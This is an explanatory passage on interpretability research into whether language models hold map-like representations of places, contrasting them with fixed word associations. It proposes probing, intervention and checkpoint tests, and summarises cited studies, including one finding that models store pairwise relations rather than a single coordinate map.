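A stricter test would keep the words the same and change only what they imply. For example, a prompt could introduce an invented port in one of two ways:

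- "To reach Villa Serena from Bergen, sail north, not south."
- "To reach Villa Serena from Bergen, sail south, not north."

The two sentences contain the same words, so their averaged static vectors are identical, and the Spanish-sounding name pulls both towards Spain or Latin America. A probe trained on ordinary places could estimate the port's latitude from a language model's activations at a later mention of the name. If the estimate were higher after the first sentence than after the second, fixed associations could not explain the difference.

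Follow-up questions would show whether the model had placed the port on a map or merely linked it with the word *north*. If it had placed the port on a map, the same change should also affect its answers about whether the port is nearer to Trondheim or Stavanger and how long the port's days are in June. Researchers could check interventions the same way. Moving a real town's activations south should change the model's answers about the town's climate and its distance from other towns, but not about its population or founding year.

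Heinzerling and Inui suggest a test that requires no invented places. They ask whether a model's answer about who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper, is right when its activations for the two men are in the right order and wrong when they are not. If the model's mistakes matched the probe's more often than expected by chance, given how accurate each is, that would be good evidence that the model uses these positions to compare people.

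Gurnee and Tegmark suggest examining copies of a model saved during training to see whether separate markers for places form a coherent geometry at a particular point or gradually. Running the same test on static vectors trained on the same growing body of text would show whether more text alone produces the change.

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) has the closest thing so far to a test that separates the possible explanations. The researchers tested whether models could infer relations that nobody had stated, including relations between entities with made-up names. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could. Made-up names have no history of co-occurrence, so fixed associations cannot explain this success.

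However, Qin and colleagues found that the models mostly stored relations as links between pairs of entities and combined the links when a task required it. The models did not seem to rely on a map that gave every entity a position in one coordinate system. For example, a model might store that Aldport is north of Brayville and Brayville is north of Corvick, and work out how Aldport relates to Corvick only when someone asks. By altering the stored links, the researchers could also implant "false memories" that changed the models' behaviour in predictable ways.

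A third possibility, besides fixed associations and a map, is that a model reasons correctly about places it has just read about without containing any layout of them. Real places may be different, because the training text covers them in millions of passages, and a layout may store that many relations more compactly than a separate link for every pair.
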